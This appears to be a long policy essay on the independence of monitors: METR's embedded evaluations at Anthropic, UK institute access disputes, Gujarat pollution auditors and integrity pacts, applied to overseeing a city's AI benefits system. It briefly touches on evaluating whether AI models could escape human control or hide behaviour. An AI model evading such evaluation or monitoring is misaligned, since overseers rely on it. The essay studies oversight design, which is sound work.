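Deep access let METR tell the public something that Anthropic's own report had not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

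In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but someone who had only that statement could not have made this criticism. Similarly, the vendor of a benefits system might tell a city that it wrongly stops "fewer than one claim in a hundred" when its internal estimate is 0.98 in a hundred with a wide margin of error. A monitor entitled to the test results would notice that the true rate could be above one in a hundred.

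Public criticism did not end METR's relationship with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and three months later METR staff were working at the company. This is encouraging, but it's one company, and a developer that couldn't tolerate criticism would probably not have invited METR.

#### Verdicts without evidence

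A monitor that can publish its conclusions but not its evidence is asking the public to trust its judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. Cotra was one of the three investigators at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity. METR's experience at Anthropic supports her argument, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

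The problem is smaller for a benefits system, where written rules settle who is entitled to the money. If the monitor reports that 20 of 100 stopped claims were valid, readers need to know how it chose the claims and who checked them, but they can understand the result without seeing the vendor's secrets.

Evaluators with deep access also have to keep secrets from their own colleagues. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. Companies have some reason to insist on such secrecy. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive. A small civil society group would be an easier target, which is another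 reason for it to read claimants' files on the city's computers and not keep copies.

### A developer that said no

All of these evaluations required a company's permission. The UK's AI Security Institute needs permission too, even though it is a government body. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* described the company's work with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary and as an "ongoing partnership", in which both had access at various stages of a model's development.

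A year later, on 1 September 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. According to the Financial Times, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access.

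Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the company had not answered its questions by publication. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access at home and abroad.

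The most likely explanation is pressure from Washington. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, at about the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. Either the US government had already finished testing Astra, or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

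*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but The Next Web's reports name only Mythos 5.1.

On 12 October, six weeks after the launch, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access to OpenAI and Anthropic models. He had lobbied for this and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

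Voluntary access had considerable value for several years, but a foreign government's request was apparently enough to interrupt it. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests such models, and the institute also had a minister to argue its case. A local welfare group would have neither the funding nor the minister. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute which relies on voluntary access "has no teeth". That is too strong, given how much the institute has found, but it had no power to insist when Anthropic declined.

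A company can refuse one evaluator and welcome another. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that investigated OpenAI's incident. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but if a company can choose its examiner, the public can't assume it chose the one most likely to find a fault. Semafor also reported that the US administration had declined to publish its framework for AI security, so American testing before release might not tell the public much either.

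### Proposals to make access a duty

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that embedded evaluators can see this material and share evidence and conclusions. The company wants evaluators who have expertise in advanced models and hold no equity in the business they examine. It is also working with SecureBio, another nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Along with other companies, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators that leaves each company to choose its partner and the terms.

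Secure AI Now wants Congress to require companies to provide what METR had to request. A legal duty could stop companies from quietly withdrawing and cover those that would never volunteer. Secure AI Now thinks the duty should also apply before release, because companies often use their best models internally for months before the public sees them.

Two proposals in the US Congress would partly achieve this, though neither was law as of 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes them.

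The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators would no longer need a company's invitation, and the company could not dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. But they would be state inspectors, and a change of administration could alter what they looked for or published. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 suggests that a government's interests in AI testing go beyond informing the public.

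Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. An auditor would then face the difficulty that Cotra describes, because it could report what a model did but would have no agreed standard for whether the model passed. Neither bill would override stronger state laws, so a state could still give outside groups a right of access that Congress had not.

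### A few insiders or many outsiders

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a small number of embedded evaluators with deep access and a large body of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. Suppose an embedded team has an 80 per cent chance of finding a particular fault, and an outside group with black-box access has only a 20 per cent chance. If ten outside groups look independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

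1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

On these invented figures, the ten outsiders do slightly better than the insiders. They also can't all lose their access because of one quarrel, and a company can't easily negotiate the wording of ten reports.

The calculation fails if the outsiders share a blind spot. If they see only decisions, for example, none of them can detect a substituted answer, and ten groups will do no better than one. If the embedded team omits an unflattering claim to protect the relationship, nobody else has seen enough to restore it. Goyal and colleagues count only one external investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

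The right mix of outsiders and insiders therefore depends on the fault. Unfair refusals show up in a system's decisions, so many outsiders can look for them. Finding hidden behaviour in a developer's model takes insiders, and perhaps more than one team of them. The two groups could also work together. If monitors in five cities found that the same model penalised irregular wages, an embedded evaluator at the model developer could look for the cause in the training data. But the evaluator's agreement would have to allow questions from outside, which an agreement limited to seven questions fixed in advance, like OpenAI's, would not.

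### The distance from a civilian monitor

METR's work concerns what a developer's models might do, often inside the developer's own offices. Even an evaluator with an Anthropic laptop and complete access wouldn't see the benefits claims that a city decides with the company's model. An estimate of how fast the company is improving its models also wouldn't help a claimant whose payment has stopped. A city could use METR's reviews to choose a model developer, but it would still need someone to monitor its own system.

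METR needs a developer's agreement for each new engagement, and the developer can decline the next one. A vendor bidding for the city's contract agrees once, while it wants the sale, to years of monitoring, and would break the contract if it later withdrew that consent. In this one respect, a small civil society group could have a stronger position than METR or the British institute. Like METR, though, the city's monitor would depend on the goodwill of any model developer that hasn't signed the contract.

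The draft contract for the benefits system already has a term on passages kept secret, so statements on redactions like METR's would be easy to add. The contract could require every report to open with a list of what the monitor had to leave out, who asked for each omission, and which conclusions depend on it. The monitor should also be free to say publicly if the city or the vendor ends the arrangement early.

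## How monitors lose their independence

The right to speak freely helps only if a monitor is willing to use it. Capture, the process by which a monitor comes to serve the people it watches, can reduce that willingness even if no one offers a bribe. The monitor may need the city to reappoint it or the vendor to let it back in, and its staff may hope to work for one of them later. After years of meetings, the monitor may also want the project to succeed.

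The most thorough evidence on how to prevent capture is about appointment and pay, and it comes from factories in western India.

### Auditors whom the factories chose

From 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily in the Indian state of Gujarat had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in its smoke and waste water. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 of these factories.

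The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for a false report. Even so, some auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300).

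The researchers changed the auditors' incentives in about half of the factories, chosen at random. They assigned each factory an auditor by lot and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

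Near the end of the second year, engineers also checked a sample of the factories that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 93 per cent of factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 per cent over it. The false readings clustered between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, presumably because a reading slightly under the limit attracts less attention than a very low one.

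| | Factories that chose their auditor | Factories in the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The reform removed about four-fifths of the false passes. Firms that audited both groups of factories at the same time reported more honestly in the reformed group, so the reform changed how firms behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

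Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The estimated average fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories outside the reform, and capping the most extreme readings roughly halves it.

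Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the parts together and had too few factories to test them separately. They also expected some parts to fail on their own. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, and assigning auditors at random wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. The bonus started a year later, so its effect can be partly separated from the rest. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, which suggests that it improved accuracy, though something else may have changed at the same time.

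More frequent inspections achieved less. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives early results from a related experiment in which retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year. They found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly, perhaps because several steps still had to follow a violation before any penalty.

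The audit reform cost about $1,300 a factory, and its benefits were tentatively estimated at $7,300 a factory. The reform lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Unlike a commercial auditor, a civil society group has a cause and a public reputation to protect. But the Gujarat audit firms had certificates to lose, and most still seem to have given customers the results they wanted.

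### India's retired officials

India's integrity pacts rely much more on the monitor's character. Officials considered letting non-governmental organisations serve as monitors but dropped the idea, according to Transparency International's *The institutionalisation of the integrity pact in India*. India's Independent External Monitors are instead "eminent persons" who have retired from senior public posts.

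The current rules are in the Central Vigilance Commission's *Adoption and implementation of Integrity Pact* (2023). The commission, a federal anti-corruption body, keeps a list of former top civil servants, military officers and heads of state companies and banks. It nominates two or three of them for each organisation that uses pacts, and the organisation appoints and pays them. They can serve there for up to three years. The rules were still in force in April 2025, when the commission issued a correction to them. For example, *Independent External monitors (IEMs)*, a notice from the defence ministry's research organisation (DRDO), names two retired officials whose terms began on 3 November 2025.

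The commission's role in nominations makes it harder for an organisation to appoint a friend. The three-year limit, which The Hindu reported as a tightening of earlier rules, also gives monitors less reason to try to win reappointment.

The pay is less well designed. The Basel Institute has described these monitors as unpaid, but under the 2023 rules they receive 25,000 rupees (about $300) a sitting, up to 300,000 rupees a year. Four meetings with the purchasing department and two with the chief executive would earn a monitor half of that maximum, and the rest depends on complaints and extra meetings. A monitor can exceed the maximum by mediating between the organisation and a contractor, but only if both agree to the mediation. One dispute can take five meetings, worth another 125,000 rupees, so a monitor whom both sides like can earn more. These are small sums for a former head of a bank,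 though, and such people may well care more about status than the fee.

The rules also build in career ties, since the list has no category for people from civil society. BDL's *Role & Functions of Independent External Monitors (IEMs)*, a notice from a state-owned missile maker, lists one monitor who had retired from the service that ran the state's ordnance factories. Someone who spent decades buying or making things for the government knows the industry well and may be fair, but may also find the government's habits easier to excuse than an outsider would.

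Critics complain more about the monitors' weak powers than about their honesty. Mrinal Suman, a retired major general, called them "a hollow institution" in *Independent Monitors* (2017). Under the defence ministry's 2006 rules, a monitor who suspected a violation could raise it unprompted. Since 2009, Suman explains, defence monitors have had to wait for the buyer to refer a complaint. The commission's general rules give monitors a slightly broader role, letting them see a quarterly summary of contracts and suggest improvements. But they mainly investigate bidders' complaints, they sign non-disclosure agreements, and the buyer can ignore their advice, so it doesn't need to capture them.

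Monitors were originally meant to have a larger role. In 2010, Governance Now's *Watchdog CVC to get eyes and ears* reported that they would bring serious irregularities directly to the Central Vigilance Commission. In 2024, the commission's *Implementation of Integrity Pact* asked organisations how many complaints they had referred to their monitors, how often they had met them and how much they had paid them. The commission presumably had no complete figures of its own.

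Defenders value the monitors for settling disputes. BDL credits them with quick solutions and faster contract awards, and Transparency International reports that many state companies said monitors had kept cases out of India's slow courts. This is a benefit, but buyers and contractors both want contracts to move quickly, so their praise is weak evidence that the monitors protected the public. Transparency International India, which wrote a favourable review in 2010, had promoted the pacts and was helping state companies adopt them.

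The pacts' most impressive results are in defence, where the ministry cancelled several contracts with foreign companies, including one worth €556 million in 2014. Ashutosh Mishra, an expert whom Transparency International consulted, thinks defence may be an outlier, because the ministry had good leadership and intense press attention, and foreign companies had less political influence than Indian ones. He worries that pacts serve as a "band-aid" that distracts from larger reforms.

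### Who pays the monitor

Other programmes have tried to put more distance between the monitor and the people it watches.

| Programme | Who pays | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| India's pacts | The organisation that the monitor watches | Extra earnings depend partly on its goodwill |
| Mexico's social witnesses | The contracting authority, at an hourly rate that the government sets | The state controls the register, the rate and the assignments |
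| European Union pilot | The European Commission | The money can stop if the project gives up EU funding |
| Nursery refurbishment, Hungary | The local council, which was also the buyer | The council may not hire a critic again |
| National Library, Latvia | An outside donor, for part of the project | The group may run out of money |
| Three pacts in Bulgaria | A fund named after the engineering company Siemens | The money comes from a company that sells to governments |

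Mexico and the European pilot address different parts of the problem. A Mexican witness doesn't have to bargain with the authority over pay but still depends on the state as a whole. The 2018 review found the safeguards against conflicts of interest too weak. In the pilot, the monitors didn't need money from the authorities they watched because the Commission paid them. The Commission was also helping to fund the projects, so it wasn't neutral, but it had good reason to want its money spent honestly.

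That reason can disappear when the funding ends, as it did on Hungary's M6 motorway. Mexico's arrangement is set by law, so a witness's pay doesn't depend on one outside funder staying interested. A city planning to use a benefits system for ten years needs monitors whose funding is independent of the buyer, as the Commission's was, and backed by a lasting law, as in Mexico.

Donor funding can also make a monitor less dependent on the buyer, but donors rarely commit for ten years. Beke and colleagues found that the Latvian project was short of money throughout, and that the monitoring might not have succeeded without the donor.

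### When the monitor joins the team

Pay and appointment are easy to see in a contract, but familiarity with officials is harder to regulate, partly because monitors need some of it. The monitors whom Beke and colleagues interviewed said that good relations with officials helped them work but that closeness could threaten their independence.

Some monitors came to feel responsible for finishing the project. They repeatedly tried to prevent delays, including delays unrelated to corruption or the pact. Transparency International's Bulgarian chapter feared that delays would damage its own image. Beke and colleagues conclude that monitors struggle to separate the success of a pact from the success of the purchase. A monitor who feels responsible for finishing a project has a reason to keep quiet about a fault that would stop it.

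In the German cities of Hannover and Bremen, monitors went beyond checking for corruption and gave broader management advice, partly because they got on well with the people involved. The advice was probably useful, but a monitor that gives advice may later have to judge the result. If the monitor of the benefits system helps the city decide which scores should stop a claim, it can hardly be impartial when claimants complain about those scores. The monitor should publish such advice at the time, so that others can judge the result.

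The need for access can also change what a monitor is willing to give up. In Latvia, the monitor accepted limits on what it could tell the public because it thought seeing the documents mattered more. METR has made similar bargains with AI companies. Each bargain may be sensible by itself, but a monitor that always chooses access over publication may end up unable to share enough of what it learns to be of much use to anyone else.

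Officials and companies may also want the monitor mainly for its reputation. Monitors told Beke and colleagues that they feared this, but the reviewers looked for it and could not confirm it. The nearest case is the nursery refurbishment in Hungary. The district council was run by a party in opposition nationally, and felt that this made it a target for state inspectors. Beke and colleagues note that the pact partly served to protect the council from political persecution. The council also paid for the monitoring, and the monitor's reports were positive overall.

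This shows that a buyer can gain from a monitor's presence whatever the monitor does, though it doesn't suggest that the reports were wrong. A vendor could similarly advertise its benefits system as "independently monitored" while the monitor was reporting serious faults. The contract could forbid the city and the vendor from mentioning the monitor in publicity unless they link to its latest report.

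### A small pool of AI evaluators

These pressures are stronger among the specialists who test the most advanced AI models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people did this work full-time outside the AI companies. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

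Evaluators generally get their funding from philanthropy and AI companies. But a company can influence an evaluator without paying it, because the company decides who gets access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may push evaluators to avoid or soften findings that could lose them access. METR has acknowledged this pressure.

Monitors can also depend on developers for computing power. Evaluators typically have a fraction of a developer's computing budget and a few days or weeks to work. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, relied on free credits from the company. An evaluator that can't afford the work without such credits depends on them much as it would on a fee, even if it can truthfully say it took no money.

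Career ties are also hard to avoid in such a small field, because many people learn to test advanced models at AI companies. Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. He and his colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. But if 30 people a year left AI companies to become evaluators and each had to wait a year, the field would always be short 30 people, about a tenth of a workforce of 300.

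They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor as Gujarat's factories did. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would be able to withdraw accreditation from audit firms that did poor work. Gujarat's experience suggests that this threat would have little effect unless someone repeated a sample of the audits.

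Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way to pay auditors because there is little evidence on which works best. They single out insurers and regulators as promising payers; an insurer, for example, loses money if it misjudges a risk. Some contributors work for organisations that could gain from the paper's proposals, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. Brundage and colleagues disclose every contributor's employer and note that contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

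An insurer would be a poor choice to pay for monitoring the benefits system. It would care about faults that lead to compensation claims, but people who don't know that software wrongly refused them money are unlikely to sue, so thousands could go unpaid without the insurer losing anything.

### A fund that no single company controls

An article in Just Security proposes independent funding on a larger scale. It describes a layer of accountability between companies and governments, made up of oversight boards, civil society watchdogs, university laboratories and user councils. The boards would choose their own members from open nominations, make binding decisions and look for risks before they cause harm.

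Companies whose products impose costs on society, such as lost jobs or psychological harm, would help pay for the whole layer through an industry-wide fund, modelled on the universal service funds that some countries have used to extend internet access. The author, who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, acknowledges that the board lacks this protection but maintains that relying on Meta's money hasn't compromised its independence. The author has publicly criticised Meta's retreat from moderating content, but isn't the best judge of the board's independence, having originally been chosen by Meta.

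A shared fund would stop any one company from cutting off a critic's funding. It would protect monitors less well against the industry as a whole, particularly if contributions were voluntary and the largest companies could threaten to leave together. A compulsory levy would be safer, with a public body collecting the money and companies having no say in who receives it.

For monitors of public contracts, the levy could be a small percentage of what governments spend on AI. If a country's public bodies spend €100 million a year on AI systems, a 2 per cent levy would raise €2 million. If monitoring a benefits system takes three people at €60,000 each, that would pay for 11 teams. The fund couldn't cover every system, but the money could go where mistakes would do the most harm. The levy on a large contract for office software could then help pay for monitoring a cheap program that decides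 who gets benefits.

### Drawing lots for the benefits system

The draft contract for the benefits system protected the monitor's fee and appointment but didn't settle who chooses the monitor. The city shouldn't choose, because the monitor watches the city as well as the vendor. A national audit office could keep a list of suitable groups, draw one at random and pay it from the levy.

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, so a factory was unlikely to be randomly assigned any particular one. But a region might have only three groups that can monitor an AI system. A vendor on good terms with one of them would have a one-in-three chance of being assigned it, and could probably befriend all three by sponsoring a few conferences. If only one group were competent, the lottery would always select it.

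The pool of possible monitors is larger if the audit office divides the job. Most of the work is reading claimants' files and talking to claimants, and a region may well have a dozen welfare advice groups that can do this. The office can choose among them by lot and employ one data analyst for several cities. The analyst then becomes the person most worth influencing, so the office should publish the analyst's methods and have someone else repeat some of the calculations.

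Many advice groups also get money from the city for other work. Suppose the group that wins the draw receives €180,000 from the levy for monitoring and €250,000 from the city for debt advice. The city doesn't control the monitoring fee, but it can still cut the larger grant. The audit office should exclude groups that depend heavily on the city's money, or draw a group from a neighbouring city. That group would know less about local conditions but would have less funding at risk.

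Gujarat's back-checks would transfer well. Retired caseworkers from another region could reread a fifth of the monitor's files without seeing its verdicts. If the monitor reads 598 files a month, they would reread about 120, which is 30 hours' work a month. The checkers shouldn't come from the other groups on the list, since two groups that check each other have a reason to be lenient. A bonus for accuracy could also work, because written rules settle most claims, but it should shrink equally for missed faults and false alarms.

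A monitor with a single five-year term would have no renewal to hope for. Three years may be too short because the monitor has to learn how the system works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of learning time at the start. The monitor's staff should also agree not to work for the city or the vendor for a year after they leave.

With these protections, a local monitor could plausibly stay independent of both the city and the vendor, though the evidence for combining them comes from commercial auditors over two years. Independence is less plausible for the specialists a monitor might call in to examine the underlying model, because even if a levy replaced the developer's money, they would still depend on the developer for access to its unpublished models and records.

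### A monitor with a cause

A group that takes nothing from the city or the vendor may still have a reason to distort its findings. It might oppose any use of software in benefits decisions, or sympathise with the mayor's opponents. Guidance for the European pilot ruled out leaders with a political affiliation. That rule wouldn't exclude a group that wants claimants to get their money, and it shouldn't, because that commitment is probably why the group's staff are willing to read 598 files a month.

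Back-checks can catch exaggeration as well as leniency. Suppose the monitor reports that 30 of 100 refusals were wrong. The checkers reread 20 of those 30, mixed with 20 that the monitor accepted. If they think only eight of the first 20 were wrong, the monitor has probably overstated the problem. If they find several wrong refusals among the other 20, it has missed some.

A monitor can also mislead people with accurate figures. It might report that the software wrongly refused 100 people last month without mentioning that caseworkers used to wrongly refuse 200 a month. The contract should therefore require every report to include certain figures, including wrongful refusals, wrongful payments and the error rate of staff on similar claims. It should also fix the publication dates, so that the monitor can't save its worst findings for just before an election and the city can't delay them until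 after it.

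## What happens when a monitor finds a fault

Even an independent monitor can't correct the faults it finds. If it shows that the benefits system wrongly stopped 100 claims last month, someone else has to pay the claimants and repair the system. The last premise of the argument for transfer is that someone will do this or face consequences for refusing.

### The steps open to a monitor

Monitors of public contracts have several ways to respond to a fault, though few of them have all six.

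| Step | Do the rules provide for it? | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Private recommendation | Yes | The 768 recommendations in the European pilot |
| Public report | Yes, within any confidentiality terms | Four reports on the Hungarian nursery, one after each phase |
| Complaint to a prosecutor or regulator | Yes, and Mexico makes it a duty if the witness detects illegal activity | A case that reached Latvia's prosecutor general |
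| Contractual penalty | Sometimes, but the authority imposes it | India's defence ministry cancelled contracts |
| Suspension | Rarely, though a monitor can recommend it | The first tender for Mexico's La Yesca dam |
| Resignation | Usually, but not for Mexico's social witnesses | Berlin's airport |

Monitors mostly prefer the milder steps. Beke and colleagues found that they usually work with the authority and the company to find a solution. One reason is that monitors find bad practice much more often than provable corruption, because a rigged tender and a badly drafted one can look the same on paper. The main reason, according to Beke and colleagues, is that monitors want to see their projects through.

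A monitor of the benefits system wouldn't need to prove intent, which would make its task easier in one respect. If the rules entitle someone to the money, the refusal is wrong whether the cause was fraud, carelessness or bad luck.

Mexico's rules leave less to the monitor's judgement. Social witnesses must report any illegal activity and can't withdraw on their own initiative. Transparency International explains that their public reports also cover any irregularities and how the authority dealt with them. The duty to report probably protects witnesses as well as the public, because an official can hardly ask a witness to overlook an offence as a favour when the law forbids it.

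This duty would be less useful for AI, since a badly designed score is rarely a crime. For lesser faults, a witness can only make recommendations. The current procurement law lets witnesses follow up on their recommendations, but they may get the same answer.

Latvia's pact for its new National Library had tougher terms. It required the culture ministry to put an anti-corruption declaration into every contract, including subcontractors' contracts. The ministry also had to exclude any supplier that violated the declaration or refused to sign it, and end that supplier's existing contracts. A city could copy these terms, but they would punish only dishonesty. Ending the contract might also leave the city with no quick way to process next month's claims.

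### A disputed emergency in Latvia

In 2004 Latvia's culture minister invited Delna, Transparency International's Latvian chapter, to monitor the library's construction in Riga. A new state agency, Three Brothers, managed the project. The pact began in September 2005, and construction lasted until August 2014. Delna had to win political support again each time the government changed.

Delna could follow the decisions of ministry staff at every level, attend internal meetings, look into outsiders' complaints and bring in its own experts.

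Delna reviewed the contracts that officials had signed before the pact and found possible irregularities involving civil servants. Its findings led the prosecutor general to investigate. Delna also suspected that several cabinet ministers had got around the procurement laws, and it asked the Constitutional Court to examine the matter. In both cases, Delna took its suspicions to a body with powers that the pact couldn't give it.

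More often, Delna found risks of corruption, and the authorities dealt with most of them adequately. The exception was a contract that the authority awarded without a public tender. It had declared an emergency, which allowed it to negotiate directly with a company. Delna objected and asked for an explanation, which the authority gave.

Delna's team couldn't agree on whether the explanation was good enough. Delna could have gone to law enforcement or complained to the European Commission. It brought in an outside mediator, and its board eventually decided to continue with the pact and not involve law enforcement. According to Beke and colleagues, the board reasoned that Delna had detected an irregularity and raised it, and that the authority had met the pact's requirements by answering transparently.

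The staff leading the monitoring disagreed. They thought Delna had damaged its reputation by staying, and they later left the organisation. Beke and colleagues don't say whether the staff left because of the dispute, but they ask whether better internal management could prevent such a split.

The board may have read the pact correctly, but the pact was flawed because the authority had to explain the emergency without having to convince anyone that it was real. Under similar terms, the vendor of the benefits system could explain, fully and honestly, that its model had learned from old fraud investigations in which people with irregular wages were overrepresented, and the system could go on refusing those people. An AI contract therefore has to include both a duty to explain faults and a duty to correct them by a deadline.

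It should also let the monitor's staff publish a dissent, as judges do in many courts. Delna's board could then have stayed while the public learned that the people closest to the project weren't satisfied.

### Staying or leaving

Many monitors could face Delna's choice. Beke and colleagues describe it as a choice between being punitive, which may end the pact, and being constructive, which may damage the monitor's reputation. If Delna had left, it would have given up its seat at the meetings and its access to the documents. Because it stayed, the ministry could still point to an independent monitor when asked about the contract.

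Leaving probably gets harder with time, because a monitor that leaves in the eighth year has to explain why it accepted the first seven. Transparency International's German chapter stayed on as monitor at Berlin's airport for ten years.

Mexico's ban on withdrawal takes away a monitor's strongest warning, but it also means that nobody can take the monitor's continued presence as approval. A monitor that is free to leave implicitly endorses the project by staying.

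If the monitor left, it would do more harm in the benefits example than on a building site, because the system would keep deciding claims and nobody would be rechecking them. The contract could instead let the monitor write a short warning for the city's website and decision letters, such as "serious fault reported on 3 May, not yet repaired". The monitor could withdraw its approval this way more than once without losing access, and claimants would see the warning when they received their decisions.

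### Who controls publication

A monitor can issue a warning like this only if it can publish without permission. Officials sometimes come to see the benefit. The Latvian authority told Beke and colleagues that public discussion of Delna's reports, including the criticism, had eventually helped the project's credibility.

Leading AI companies have endorsed the same principle but have been slower to put it into contracts. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

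According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can disclose that it has made large cuts.

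Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR two days after the Reuters report. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, writes that the company can't veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. Both can be true, because a company with no veto can still remove much of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research.

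The exception for new firms would matter most to a city. A local civil society group would be new to almost every vendor, so a vendor that followed Anthropic's practice would expect to approve the group's reports, at least at first. The city also decides whether to keep the system at the time of those first reports.

#### Good reasons for secrecy

The companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the negotiators have discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure seems better for the public, because it restricts where evaluators work and not what they write. It would still make evaluators harder to find, since the field has only a few hundred specialists. But if company staff watched the evaluators, other employees might speak less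 frankly to them.

Restrictions on people don't solve the whole problem. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

A benefits system also has some secrets of this kind, though fewer. If the monitor published the exact combination of details that triggers a fraud check, a few people would use it to avoid the check. The monitor can report that the system wrongly refuses people with irregular wages without publishing the score at which it refuses them. If the monitor finds a security hole that exposes claimants' files, it should wait to publish until the vendor has fixed it or a set deadline has passed.

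Monitors also make mistakes, and a false accusation can ruin a small vendor, so the monitor should show the city and the vendor a draft and let them correct the facts. Each week of delay means about 23 more wrongful refusals, so they should have no more than a week to respond. They should have a right to comment on the draft but not to approve it.

### The rules the White House didn't publish

The public doesn't know what the US government is trying to find out in its own reviews of AI models, which even a redacted report would usually make clear.

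In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials went through the finished framework with a select group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework and that the order didn't require it to.

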